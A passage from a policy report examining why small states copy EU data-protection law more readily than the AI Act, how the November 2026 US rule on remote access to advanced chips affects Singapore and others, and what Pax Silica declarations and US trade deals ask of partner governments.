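- Courts can award up to 10,000 shekels (about $3,000) without proof of harm, and people have seven years to sue instead of two.

The first change matches one of Article 45's requirements almost exactly. The Privacy Protection Authority called the amendment an important step in Israel's alignment with EU law and its recognition as adequate. It also mentioned AI and cyber threats, so adequacy was not the only motive. The Commission had confirmed Israel's adequacy status before parliament voted, so if adequacy influenced the vote, it did so through the prospect of the next review.

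### Similar laws without the status

Singapore has no EU adequacy decision. Its Personal Data Protection Act dates from 2012, before the GDPR, and does not apply to public agencies. That exemption would probably be an obstacle to getting one, since Article 45 of the GDPR requires the Commission to look at how public authorities obtain and use data. Singapore also has less incentive than Switzerland to remove the exemption, because it sells a much smaller share of its exports to the EU.

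The UAE does not have an adequacy decision either, but two financial free zones there, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, have their own commercial laws and courts, and their data protection laws are much closer to the GDPR. These laws, from 2020 and 2021, draw heavily on the GDPR and include similar individual rights and duties to report breaches. Each zone also decides which foreign jurisdictions are safe destinations for data, as the EU does through adequacy decisions.

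Copying EU law therefore doesn't require a reward from the EU. The UAE's free zones compete for international banks and law firms, many of which already follow the GDPR for their European clients and are presumably attracted in part by familiar rules. The zones might also hope that the Commission will one day recognise their data protection as adequate, since Article 45 of the GDPR allows it to do so for a single territory within a country. But the Commission would also have to examine the powers of the UAE's security agencies, and a free zone cannot change federal security law.

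### What a country gets for copying the AI Act

If Singapore copied the AI Act word for word, a Singaporean company selling hiring software in Germany would have the same duties under the EU's Act as before. It would gain no easier access to the EU market, and it would have similar duties at home. If it wanted to follow a single standard, it could already sell its EU version everywhere. Singaporean companies with no European customers would face new costs and get nothing from the EU in return.

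The closest thing to a reward for copying the AI Act is a mutual recognition agreement, a treaty by which two parties accept each other's product tests and certificates. Such an agreement could spare a manufacturer of AI-equipped medical devices a second round of testing. It would do little for most software in the Annex III categories, such as hiring tools, because that software usually needs no outside test.

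The Commission can also use adequacy decisions to influence the content of laws modelled on the EU's. According to ITIF, Japan already had a data protection law but had to adopt supplementary rules for data from the EU before it could get an adequacy decision. Israel's 2023 safeguards came about in a similar way. No similar review applies to governments that borrow from the AI Act, so they can copy only the parts they like.

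Norway is incorporating the whole AI Act into its law, but this is weak evidence about voluntary copying. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members are obliged by treaty to take over EU single-market legislation in exchange for full access to that market, which is a much larger reward than adequacy.

### Which countries have borrowed from the AI Act

Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis reports that her study found only two countries, Canada and Brazil, drafting frameworks similar to the AI Act. She does not explain in her article how she chose the countries or measured similarity. She also singles out Peru for having two AI laws that resemble the EU's, so her count seems to cover only bills in larger economies. She lists the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland among the governments that had taken a lighter approach.

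The article was written after the Brazilian Senate's vote in late 2024, and legislatures have passed more laws since. The table adds the main statutes to Bologa's examples.

| Country | Status | Shared with the AI Act | Different from the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | First AI law passed in July 2023 | Risk-based approach | Analysts doubt that the state can enforce it |
| South Korea | Passed December 2024, in force January 2026 | Duties based on risk; transparency | No banned practices; outside certification is voluntary; low fines |
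| Kazakhstan | Signed November 2025 | Risk levels; a list of banned uses, including social scoring | Far smaller fines |
| Vietnam | Passed December 2025, in force March 2026 | Risk levels; assessment of high-risk systems before use | Adds a state fund for AI development |
| Brazil | Bill passed the Senate in December 2024 | Excessive, high and lower risk categories | Senators softened some high-risk duties |
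| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Risk-based duties | Never became law |

South Korea is the clearest example of selective borrowing from the AI Act. Bologa writes that its AI Basic Act requires developers of "high-impact" systems to file a risk review with the science ministry, and that most supervision happens after a system is on the market. The maximum fine is 30 million won, which she converts to about €21,000. The AI Act's highest fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, and the €35 million alone is more than 1,600 times as large. South Korea also pairs its rules with tax breaks and research money for its own AI companies.

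Yet South Korea has had an EU adequacy decision for personal data since December 2021, and the Commission confirmed it after a review in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission concluded first review of South Korea adequacy decision*. It has thus met the EU's standard for data protection, where the Commission checks the result, but with no such check on its AI rules, it has adopted a much lighter version of the EU's approach.

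Peru's first law is weak evidence of copying the final AI Act, because the EU was still negotiating the Act's text when the law passed in July 2023. Kazakhstan's list of banned uses is stronger evidence, because the OECD Principles contain no such list. None of the countries in the table is as small and trade-dependent as Singapore or Switzerland.

### Does copying help the country that copies?

Bhatti calls the spread of EU digital law "regulatory imperialism" and advises countries in the Global South to reject wholesale adoption of EU-style rules on data and AI. ITIF takes money from technology companies and generally favours light regulation, so its conclusion is unsurprising. But parts of the argument are persuasive, because countries that copy EU rules had no vote on them, and a poorer government may have better uses for the lawyers and engineers a new regulator needs.

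As her strongest example, she wrote that India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa had all adopted GDPR-style laws without obtaining an EU adequacy decision. The Center for Data Innovation published this on 26 January 2026, the same date the Commission's list gives for Brazil's adequacy decision.

Kenya has since come close to adequacy too. On 16 November 2026 the EU's justice commissioner and Kenya's data commissioner announced progress towards mutual adequacy, which their *Joint press statement* (McGrath and Kassait, 2026) describes as the first such partnership between the EU and an African country. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026) reports that the talks have concluded, though a decision still has to go through the formal steps. Kenya passed its data protection law in 2019, so companies there will have carried its costs for at least seven years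 before seeing this benefit. Bhatti was wrong to suggest that the EU reserves adequacy for its major trading partners, but right that a country may wait a long time for it.

Her figures on economic harm are less convincing. She cites a study that attributed a 9.1 percent fall in South Africa's gross output and a 7.8 percent fall in Indonesia's to growing restrictions on data between 2013 and 2018. The GDPR began to apply only in May 2018, so these figures cannot measure the economic effect of laws modelled on it. The study covered restrictions on data flows in general, especially rules that require companies to store data locally. The GDPR makes transfers abroad harder but does not generally require local storage, and its adequacy decisions allow data to move to countries whose protections the EU considers sufficient.

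Bhatti also contrasts Kenya's start-up boom before 2019 with the later decline of its open government data portal. She lists unclear responsibilities and a lack of money among the likely causes of the decline. Without a comparison with similar countries, it is impossible to tell how much the new law mattered.

The argument about capacity also doesn't carry over easily to rich small states. Switzerland and Israel could afford a regulator, already had EU adequacy decisions and would have lost something by letting them lapse. However, her case is stronger for AI rules than for data protection, since a country that copied the AI Act would bear the costs without any prospect of an adequacy decision.

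Others think the EU's influence is recovering. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Of those that mentioned the AI Act in their public disclosures, 47 percent had headquarters outside the EU. The Brussels Times' opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* adds that more of these companies came from the United States than from any other non-EU country. It argues that large fines and the cost of running separate systems will lead global companies to treat the Act as their standard.

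The 47 percent is a share of the companies that cite the Act, not of all companies outside the EU. If 80 percent of the sample (an invented figure) came from outside the EU and nationality made no difference, 80 percent of the companies citing the Act would be foreign. A result of 47 percent would then mean that foreign companies cite it much less often than European ones. A company may also mention the Act only because it sells in the EU and has to comply there. According to the opinion article, some American firms responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services.

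The disclosures describe only companies, so they cannot show how the companies' conduct affects governments' decisions to copy the Act. If multinationals do adopt the Act worldwide, governments may feel less need to copy it, because their citizens already get some of the protection. Or they may find it easier to copy, because the largest companies have already paid to comply.

### Why the AI Act has spread less

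Almada expects the EU to have limited influence on AI rules elsewhere, and *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) finds the Brussels effect less apparent than when the EU was regulating e-commerce and social media. The lack of a reward for copying the AI Act is one of several possible causes of this weaker effect.

One obvious reason is time. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so in December 2026 it is 28 months old. When the GDPR was that age, in September 2018, Brazil had just passed its law, the Swiss revision was still a bill, and Kenya's law and Israel's Amendment 13 were yet to come. By that comparison, the AI Act is not clearly behind. The GDPR also had a head start because it replaced a 1995 directive under which the Commission was already granting adequacy decisions. Many countries only had to update a data protection law, whereas an AI statute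 is usually new.

But a shortage of time better explains why some governments have stayed silent than why others rejected the EU model. Several on Bologa's list had considered it and chosen something else. She reports two explanations from legal scholars. Ugo Pagallo thinks the Act is too complex to copy, because it combines product-safety checks, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes in one statute. Almada and Radu point out that the EU acted before international talks on AI had finished. Bologa adds that the Act makes companies pay for assessment before they can launch anything. But she overstates this when she writes that start-ups must pay auditors, since most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own systems.

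The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties until December 2027 cannot explain decisions made before 2026, but it matters more for future ones. A country that had copied the original timetable would now have stricter rules in force than the EU, and a cautious government has good reason to wait in case the duties change again. American opposition also came too late to explain Singapore's approach, because the Trump administration turned against AI regulation in 2025, after Singapore had relied on voluntary guidance for years. Nor did that opposition stop Kazakhstan and Vietnam from passing their laws afterwards.

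The explanation that the AI Act offers no reward comparable to an adequacy decision fits Switzerland and Israel best. Both rewrote their privacy laws with adequacy in view, and neither has passed a general AI act. Comparing privacy and AI law within each country holds its trade with the EU constant while the reward changes. However, the subject changes too, and governments may want AI investment more than they want lax privacy rules. The explanation fits less well elsewhere, since Vietnam and Kazakhstan borrowed from the AI Act without a reward. If many more governments do the same once the Act's high-risk duties apply in the EU, and the EU still offers nothing in return, it will look more likely that the AI Act had been copied less because countries had had less time to copy it.

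## How do US chip export controls reach into other countries?

A company can avoid the AI Act by staying out of the EU market, but US chip controls bind even companies with no American customers, offices or shareholders. A distributor in Malaysia that sells servers containing Nvidia chips to a data centre in Singapore may need a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even though neither company is American and the servers never pass through the United States.

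### Why a sale between two foreign companies can need a licence

The Export Administration Regulations, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. They apply to an item wherever it goes. Sending an item from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and changing its user or use within a foreign country is an "in-country transfer". Like exports from the United States, both can require a licence.

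Factories in Taiwan make most of the leading AI chips. The chips fall under American law through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule applies to advanced computing items whatever their destination.

Whether a sale of controlled chips needs a licence depends on where they are going, who will receive them and what the recipient will do with them.

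BIS sorts destinations into country groups. Groups that begin with A contain partners of the United States, and groups that begin with D contain countries that raise a particular concern, such as national security (D:1), missile technology (D:4) or an American arms embargo (D:5). China, Iran and North Korea are in D:5. A country can belong to several groups. Israel, for example, is in both D:4 and A:6, a group of partners that includes Singapore. Switzerland is in A:5, the group that gets the most favourable treatment.

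Under the ultimate parent test, a chip sale can need a US licence because of who owns the buyer. A company registered in Singapore, with Singaporean directors and staff, may belong to a Cayman Islands holding company owned by a company in Shenzhen. BIS treats the Singaporean company like its owner in Shenzhen, so the seller needs a licence.

Controls on use depend on what the seller knows. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. A distributor therefore can't protect itself by not asking what a customer plans to do with the chips.

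Licence exceptions allow some shipments that would otherwise need a licence. Exporters check for themselves whether a shipment meets the published conditions, without applying for the exception, and break the law if they misjudge them. In 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing and required exporters to notify the bureau about exports of certain chips just below the performance limit, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

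### From the 2023 rule to the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revision took effect on 17 November 2023 and made two changes that matter for small states. It extended the licence requirement to destinations in country groups D:1 and D:4, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as the researcher Lennart Heim recalls in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Countries that also belonged to A:5 or A:6, such as Israel, were exempt. The revision also introduced the ultimate parent test for chips, which applies in every country.

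The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, from the last days of the Biden administration, was far more ambitious. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and then relaxed the requirement by tier:

- The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies there could buy chips almost freely.
- The middle tier contained most of the world, including Switzerland, Singapore, the UAE and Israel. Each country had a cap for 2025 to 2027 equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Companies could get more by becoming "validated end users", which had to meet security standards.
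- The bottom tier contained Macau and the D:5 countries, which could expect refusals.

The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced AI models. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and some parts were to start in January 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

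The American chip industry's association, SIA (2025), objected that the government had written such a far-reaching rule without formally consulting the industry. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggested that middle-tier countries might form a bloc and look for a "Third Way". In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

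The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left the Diffusion Rule's text in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts were still in effect. Some of its provisions had restated older requirements. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the most important of these, the ultimate parent test of 2023, still applied. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the test had remained "fully in force" throughout.

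Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) finds that the Trump administration has applied many of the Diffusion Rule's security and customer-checking requirements without its tiers, through case-by-case decisions and agreements with individual countries. A middle-tier country could have read the Diffusion Rule to find out what it had to do to get more chips, but under the approach that followed, its government had to negotiate.

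The November 2026 chip rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items and a licence exception for chip manufacturing. It also restored the older licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

The table shows whether an ordinary buyer in each country needed a licence because of its location. "Ordinary" means that the buyer has no parent company in Macau or a D:5 country and rents no computing power to companies from those places. Buyers with such a parent have needed a licence in all four countries since November 2023.

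| Step | Switzerland | Singapore | UAE | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 rule | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Middle tier, national cap | Middle tier, national cap | Middle tier, national cap | Middle tier, national cap |
| Non-enforcement from May 2025 | No, in practice | No, in practice | Yes | No, in practice |
| Guidance of 31 May 2026 | No change | No change | No change | No change |
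| November 2026 chip rule | No | Yes, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has US headquarters | Not named; since July 2026, no licence for the government and approved companies | Presumably no |

The last entry for Israel is an inference. The November rule restores the earlier requirement for D:4 countries, and presumably also the exemption for those that, like Israel, are in A:6 as well. Singapore is in none of the D groups, so the restored requirement did not cover it and BIS had to name it separately.

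Singapore and the UAE have largely changed places since 2023, when ordinary buyers needed a licence in the UAE but not in Singapore.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has two main parts, one about destinations and one about remote use. It refers to AI throughout as "super intelligence", following an executive order.

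The destination part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the shipment is reported to BIS. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the American-headquartered companies must file monthly reports themselves. But Morrison Foerster places the duty on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips, so a Singaporean data centre with an American owner would normally rely on its supplier to report.

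The exemption makes the ultimate parent test favour American companies. A Chinese parent makes a licence necessary anywhere in the world, while an American parent removes the need for one in these five countries. A Singaporean, Japanese or German parent doesn't change whether a licence is needed.

The remote-use part applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS will consider applications case by case. Companies from these places already needed a licence to buy the chips, and BIS calls the new requirement a "logical extension" of that control to renting them.

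Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A newer Nvidia chip, the B200, has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them reach the threshold. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips, so the threshold also covers much smaller projects. A start-up renting a few dozen chips is still well below it.

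BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance workloads over a network, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

The licence requirement can also arise long after the chips have arrived. If a data centre operator bought chips to serve local banks and later wants to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese-owned company, that change of use requires a licence first, even if the operator took no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement. American export law normally ignores small amounts of American content in foreign products, but the part covering remote use has no such minimum.

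To comply, data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. This check is broader than the licence test. For example, serving a Singaporean software company with a 10 percent Chinese shareholder would not normally require a licence, because the company does not have a Chinese ultimate parent. A data centre operator would still have to find out about the shareholding and confirm that it does not amount to control.

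Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users of a shop or social network see, are exempt from the remote-use part. BIS says they "do not pose the same national security threat". But the same chips can run a recommender and train a language model on the same day, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, does both kinds of work. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore needs a way to know what its customer is running, and customers may be reluctant to reveal this.

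Further changes affect companies that design chips. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and they have fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country to which exports need a licence. A Singaporean start-up designing an advanced chip for a purpose other than AI may now find it harder to get a factory in Taiwan to make it.

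Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond by restricting imports from them, adding licence requirements or lowering their status in the export control system. It may also put foreign companies and individuals on the Entity List, a register of parties that need a licence to receive American goods, or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions could affect goods other than chips. The United States buys about a tenth of Singapore's goods exports, so Singapore's government has a reason to police data centres for the department even though no Singaporean law requires it to.

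### What applied on 19 November and what comes later

News reports gave several dates for the rule because it appeared in stages. BIS dated its press release 15 November, filed the text for public inspection on the 16th and published it in the Federal Register on the 19th, when the rule took effect.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had a 90-day grace period to obtain licences. But the text gives this period only to data centres that were providing significant computing power to companies from Macau or D:5 countries before publication. A distributor with an unfilled order from an ordinary Singaporean company had no grace period.

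| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Licences for the five countries; licences for new shipments to data centres that serve restricted companies above the threshold, and for changes of use; end of the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 30-day period | Relief for some shipments that were already on their way, if they meet the conditions |
| 19 January 2027 | Last day for public comments |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing data centres must have a licence to continue serving restricted companies above the threshold |

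By the last deadline, 90 days after publication, an existing data centre must have obtained the licence or it may "face future export restrictions". A pending application to BIS would not be enough. In early December 2026 a Singaporean operator with a large Chinese customer could still serve that customer without a licence, but an ordinary competitor could no longer buy new chips without one.

### Three data centres in Singapore

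Three imaginary data centres in Singapore each have 1,000 H100 chips and want to buy 1,000 more. The first belongs to an American cloud company and has no Chinese customers. The second and third have Singaporean owners. The second serves only Singaporean banks and hospitals. The third has rented its chips to the local subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer since 2025, and plans to rent the new ones to the same customer.

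| Data centre | To buy new chips | To continue using existing chips |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned | No licence; the sale has to be reported | No licence |
| Singaporean, local customers | Licence, because the chips are going to Singapore | No licence |
| Singaporean, Chinese-owned customer | Licence, because of both the destination and the use | Licence by 17 February 2027 |

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is concerned that chips sold to Singapore may end up elsewhere, so it requires a licence for sales to any buyer there without an American parent. This includes a data centre that serves hospitals, even if nobody suspects its customers of anything.

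The data centre with the Chinese-owned customer is over the threshold because it rents the customer 1,000 chips with a TPP of about 15,800 each, or 15.8 million in total. If it cut the rental to 700 chips, the total would be about 11.1 million, and it could keep serving the customer without a licence, though it would still need one to buy new chips, as any local company would. The same would be true if the customer used the chips only to recommend products to online shoppers.

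The remote-use part also applies to American-owned cloud companies. If the American cloud company rented 1,000 chips to the Chinese subsidiary, it would be over the threshold too, and its supplier would need a licence for new chips meant for that customer. If the subsidiary bought the chips instead, the seller would need a licence even for a small number of controlled chips, as has been the case since November 2023.

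### The security case

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This reasoning made sense when customers abroad were using remote computers for ordinary business software. It became harder to defend once the United States began restricting chips because of the AI models people could train on them. A Chinese developer can train the same model on rented chips in Malaysia as on its own chips in Beijing.

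The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted at least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries, and stressed that such rentals were legal at the time. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the congressional Select Committee on the CCP quotes its chairman, John Moolenaar, who welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had used for years.

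BIS argues that companies from these countries could use large amounts of rented computing power to build models that help their armed forces and intelligence services, and mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It is describing what advanced models might do, not what anyone has been found to do with rented chips. Carnegie's count covers attempts to get access and doesn't show how much computing power the eleven obtained. The argument for treating rented and purchased chips alike doesn't depend on such findings. If the restriction on buying is justified, letting the same companies rent the same chips would defeat much of its purpose.

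The American government has been inconsistent about restricting purchases. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China from a policy of refusal to case-by-case review. Morgan Lewis notes that approval depends on conditions, including checks on customers. Chinese companies can now buy or rent at least some chips with American permission. The November rule thus gives Washington more control over access without cutting it off.

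The rule also has a gap inside the United States. It requires a licence to export chips, or to reexport or transfer them abroad, so it does not seem to cover chips that stay in American data centres. According to Carnegie, Chinese companies could lawfully rent those as well. If this is still true, a Chinese developer that was refused chips to rent in Singapore could try to rent them in Virginia.

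### Objections to the rule

BIS may not have clear legal authority over remote access to chips. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on a bill before the US Senate, says that existing controls do not clearly cover chips rented through the cloud, and supports the bill as a way to secure that authority. A version of the bill passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. BIS avoids part of the problem by regulating the supply of chips to data centres, where its authority is much better established, instead of declaring every rental an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not completely overturn it.

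This approach works less well for chips already in place. When a Singaporean data centre continues an existing rental, nobody ships anything and the use does not change. That may be why these operators face the threat of future restrictions under the rule. The threat is still effective, because a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon lose customers.

The controls burden foreign cloud companies more than American ones. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that operators now have to know who ultimately uses their computing power as well as who buys equipment. A large American cloud company already has lawyers and software for checking customers, and it doesn't need the destination licence. A Singaporean competitor has to acquire both, apply for licences and wait for the answers.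 A customer might reasonably prefer the company that can expand without waiting for US approval. The rule therefore gives American companies a commercial advantage in all five countries, whether or not that is its purpose.

Suppliers can also go further than the rule requires. A week after the rule took effect, *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (The National, 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping chips to the region. If the halt covers American-owned data centres, their exemption is of little use for now. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Singapore's government was assessing the impact and that the rule could end the region's data centre boom.

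The rule may also be hard to enforce, because BIS has to process applications from five more countries and from existing data centres that need an answer by February, and also detect foreign operators that hide a customer's real owner. Bureaucracy Times asks whether better enforcement of the existing controls would have achieved as much, and how the government will measure success. The rule shifts much of the work to companies, which must check their customers and report certain shipments. This helps with operators that want to comply but does little about smugglers, who were already breaking the law and can submit false papers for a licence as easily as for a sale.

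The objection to the choice of countries is the hardest to assess. BIS describes the five as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but it gives no country-by-country account of the evidence, according to Bureaucracy Times. Singapore distributes technology to the whole region, so many chips would pass through it even if every buyer were honest. The US government may have intelligence it cannot publish, and officials' suspicions about one Singapore-based company, Megaspeed, were already public. But without published criteria, governments cannot tell what changes would get them off the list or how close they are to being added to it.

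Companies and governments had no chance to raise these points beforehand because BIS issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. BIS relied on a 2018 export control law that allows this. The chip industry had made a similar complaint about the Diffusion Rule, although that rule gave most companies four months to prepare.

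## What do trade deals and alliances ask of small states?

The United States did not need Singapore's consent to require licences for chips shipped there, but in other cases it does seek consent. Since December 2025 it has gathered signatures for several declarations on AI supply chains, and it has put promises to follow American controls into trade agreements. The EU and China also make requests of small states. Some of these texts oblige a government to do much more than others.

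### Pax Silica and its founding declaration

Pax Silica is a group of governments, led by the US State Department, that aims to secure what AI depends on, from minerals and electricity to chips, data centres and models. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, lists these signatories and describes the declaration as non-binding.

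At the end of December 2025, the UAE had only joined the early discussions of Pax Silica (Ang, *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, 2025), though the think tank CEPA counts it among the founders. It signed in 2026, as did India, Qatar, the Philippines and others. Ten more joined in the week of a second summit in June (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026), and by August there were 25 signatories (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*).

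Switzerland has probably not signed on to Pax Silica. It was not a founder, and in June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* named 21 of the group's 24 members without listing Switzerland.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains nothing about how governments should regulate AI products. Most of what its signatories "believe", "recognize" and "encourage" concerns investment and reliable suppliers. The passage closest to the chip controls is about the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies. "Respective" means that each government enforces its own policies, so Singapore did not promise to adopt American export controls by signing. The signatories also intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices. The declaration doesn't name China, but few readers have doubted that its drafters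 had China in mind.

The Carnegie Endowment sees Pax Silica as the first part of an effort to promote the American technology stack of chips, cloud services and models. On this reading, Washington is asking partners to buy its products more than to copy its laws. An essay by Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the initiative, gives critics some reason to think so. In it, he called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and urged countries to rely on partnerships with the United States (quoted in Simanjuntak 2026, Asia Society Policy Institute).

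### What the later declarations add

The June summit also produced the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which does mention regulation. Its signatories "support the adoption of policies and frameworks that advance technological innovation and promote investment". They "aim to champion" a regulatory environment that lets companies test, deploy and scale "secure and trusted" AI. They also plan joint research and will explore exporting their AI technology together.

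The National reported that Helberg described the message as a warning against approaching AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". MLex went further, summarizing the text as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. But the text doesn't require signatories to choose between the two. A government could sign it and still pass a demanding AI law, arguing that clear rules encourage investment.

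An earlier version that India and the United States signed in February 2026 seems to have been firmer. According to Asianet Newsable, Helberg wrote at the time that both sides "pledge to adopt and mainstream" regulatory regimes that promote innovation. The June text replaces the pledge to adopt with support for adoption. The wording may have been softened to attract more signatories, though no negotiator has confirmed this.

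Thirty-five governments signed the June statement, more than belonged to Pax Silica. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that Bahrain, for instance, signed without having joined the group. The UAE also signed, and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) presents the signature as part of the country's effort to shape a trusted AI ecosystem. None of the Japanese, Emirati or American press accounts of the summit lists Switzerland among the 35.

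A third text followed on 15 November 2026, when ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration. They included Singapore, the UAE and Israel, but not Switzerland or the EU. The declaration sets out two categories of assets to protect, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The first is sensitive technology, including software and know-how, that could give a hostile state an advantage if stolen or transferred. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and data systems.

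The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect these assets, and they proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and one on security. The working groups are the first part of Pax Silica that could produce detailed common rules, because officials who meet regularly can compare their controls and press each other to close gaps.

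Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, calls the US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies "Collaborative Sovereignty" and argues that states cannot build technological sovereignty in isolation (Israel National News, *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, 2026). Askal also offers the coalition Israel's experience in defence and cybersecurity, presenting Israel as a supplier of security expertise as well as a state that needs protection.

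A company can offer to do more than any declaration requires. In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 proposed a system that would continuously verify where the American chips in its data centres are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Middle East AI News reports that G42 pitched the system as a model for other Pax Silica countries. If they adopted it, an Emirati company would be helping to design how American controls work abroad.

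### Promises in trade agreements

Most Southeast Asian countries have stayed out of Pax Silica and negotiated with Washington separately. Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements in October 2025, and Indonesia followed in February 2026. Simanjuntak thinks these governments saw separate deals as a way to get investment and market access without formally aligning themselves with the United States. That is hard to maintain in Malaysia's case, because its trade agreement calls for much more alignment than the Pax Silica declaration it avoided.

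Under the US–Malaysia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, Malaysia must align with American export controls on sensitive technology and keep its companies from "backfilling", or supplying customers whom American companies have had to refuse. If the United States restricts imports from a third country on economic or national security grounds, it can notify Malaysia, which must then adopt a measure with equivalent effect or agree on a timetable. Malaysian ministers have stressed that this requirement applies only to security concerns the two countries share.

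The digital clauses in Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States bar it from imposing digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. Malaysia must also consult Washington before making a digital trade deal with another country if the deal would jeopardise essential American interests. The clauses do not define those interests. They also do not specify how Malaysia should regulate hiring software or chatbots.

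Malaysia accepted these terms in exchange for tariff relief on some of its exports. The terms bind Malaysia only after both governments have completed their domestic procedures. The deal has since become less attractive because the US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency-powers law used to impose the original tariffs did not authorise them.

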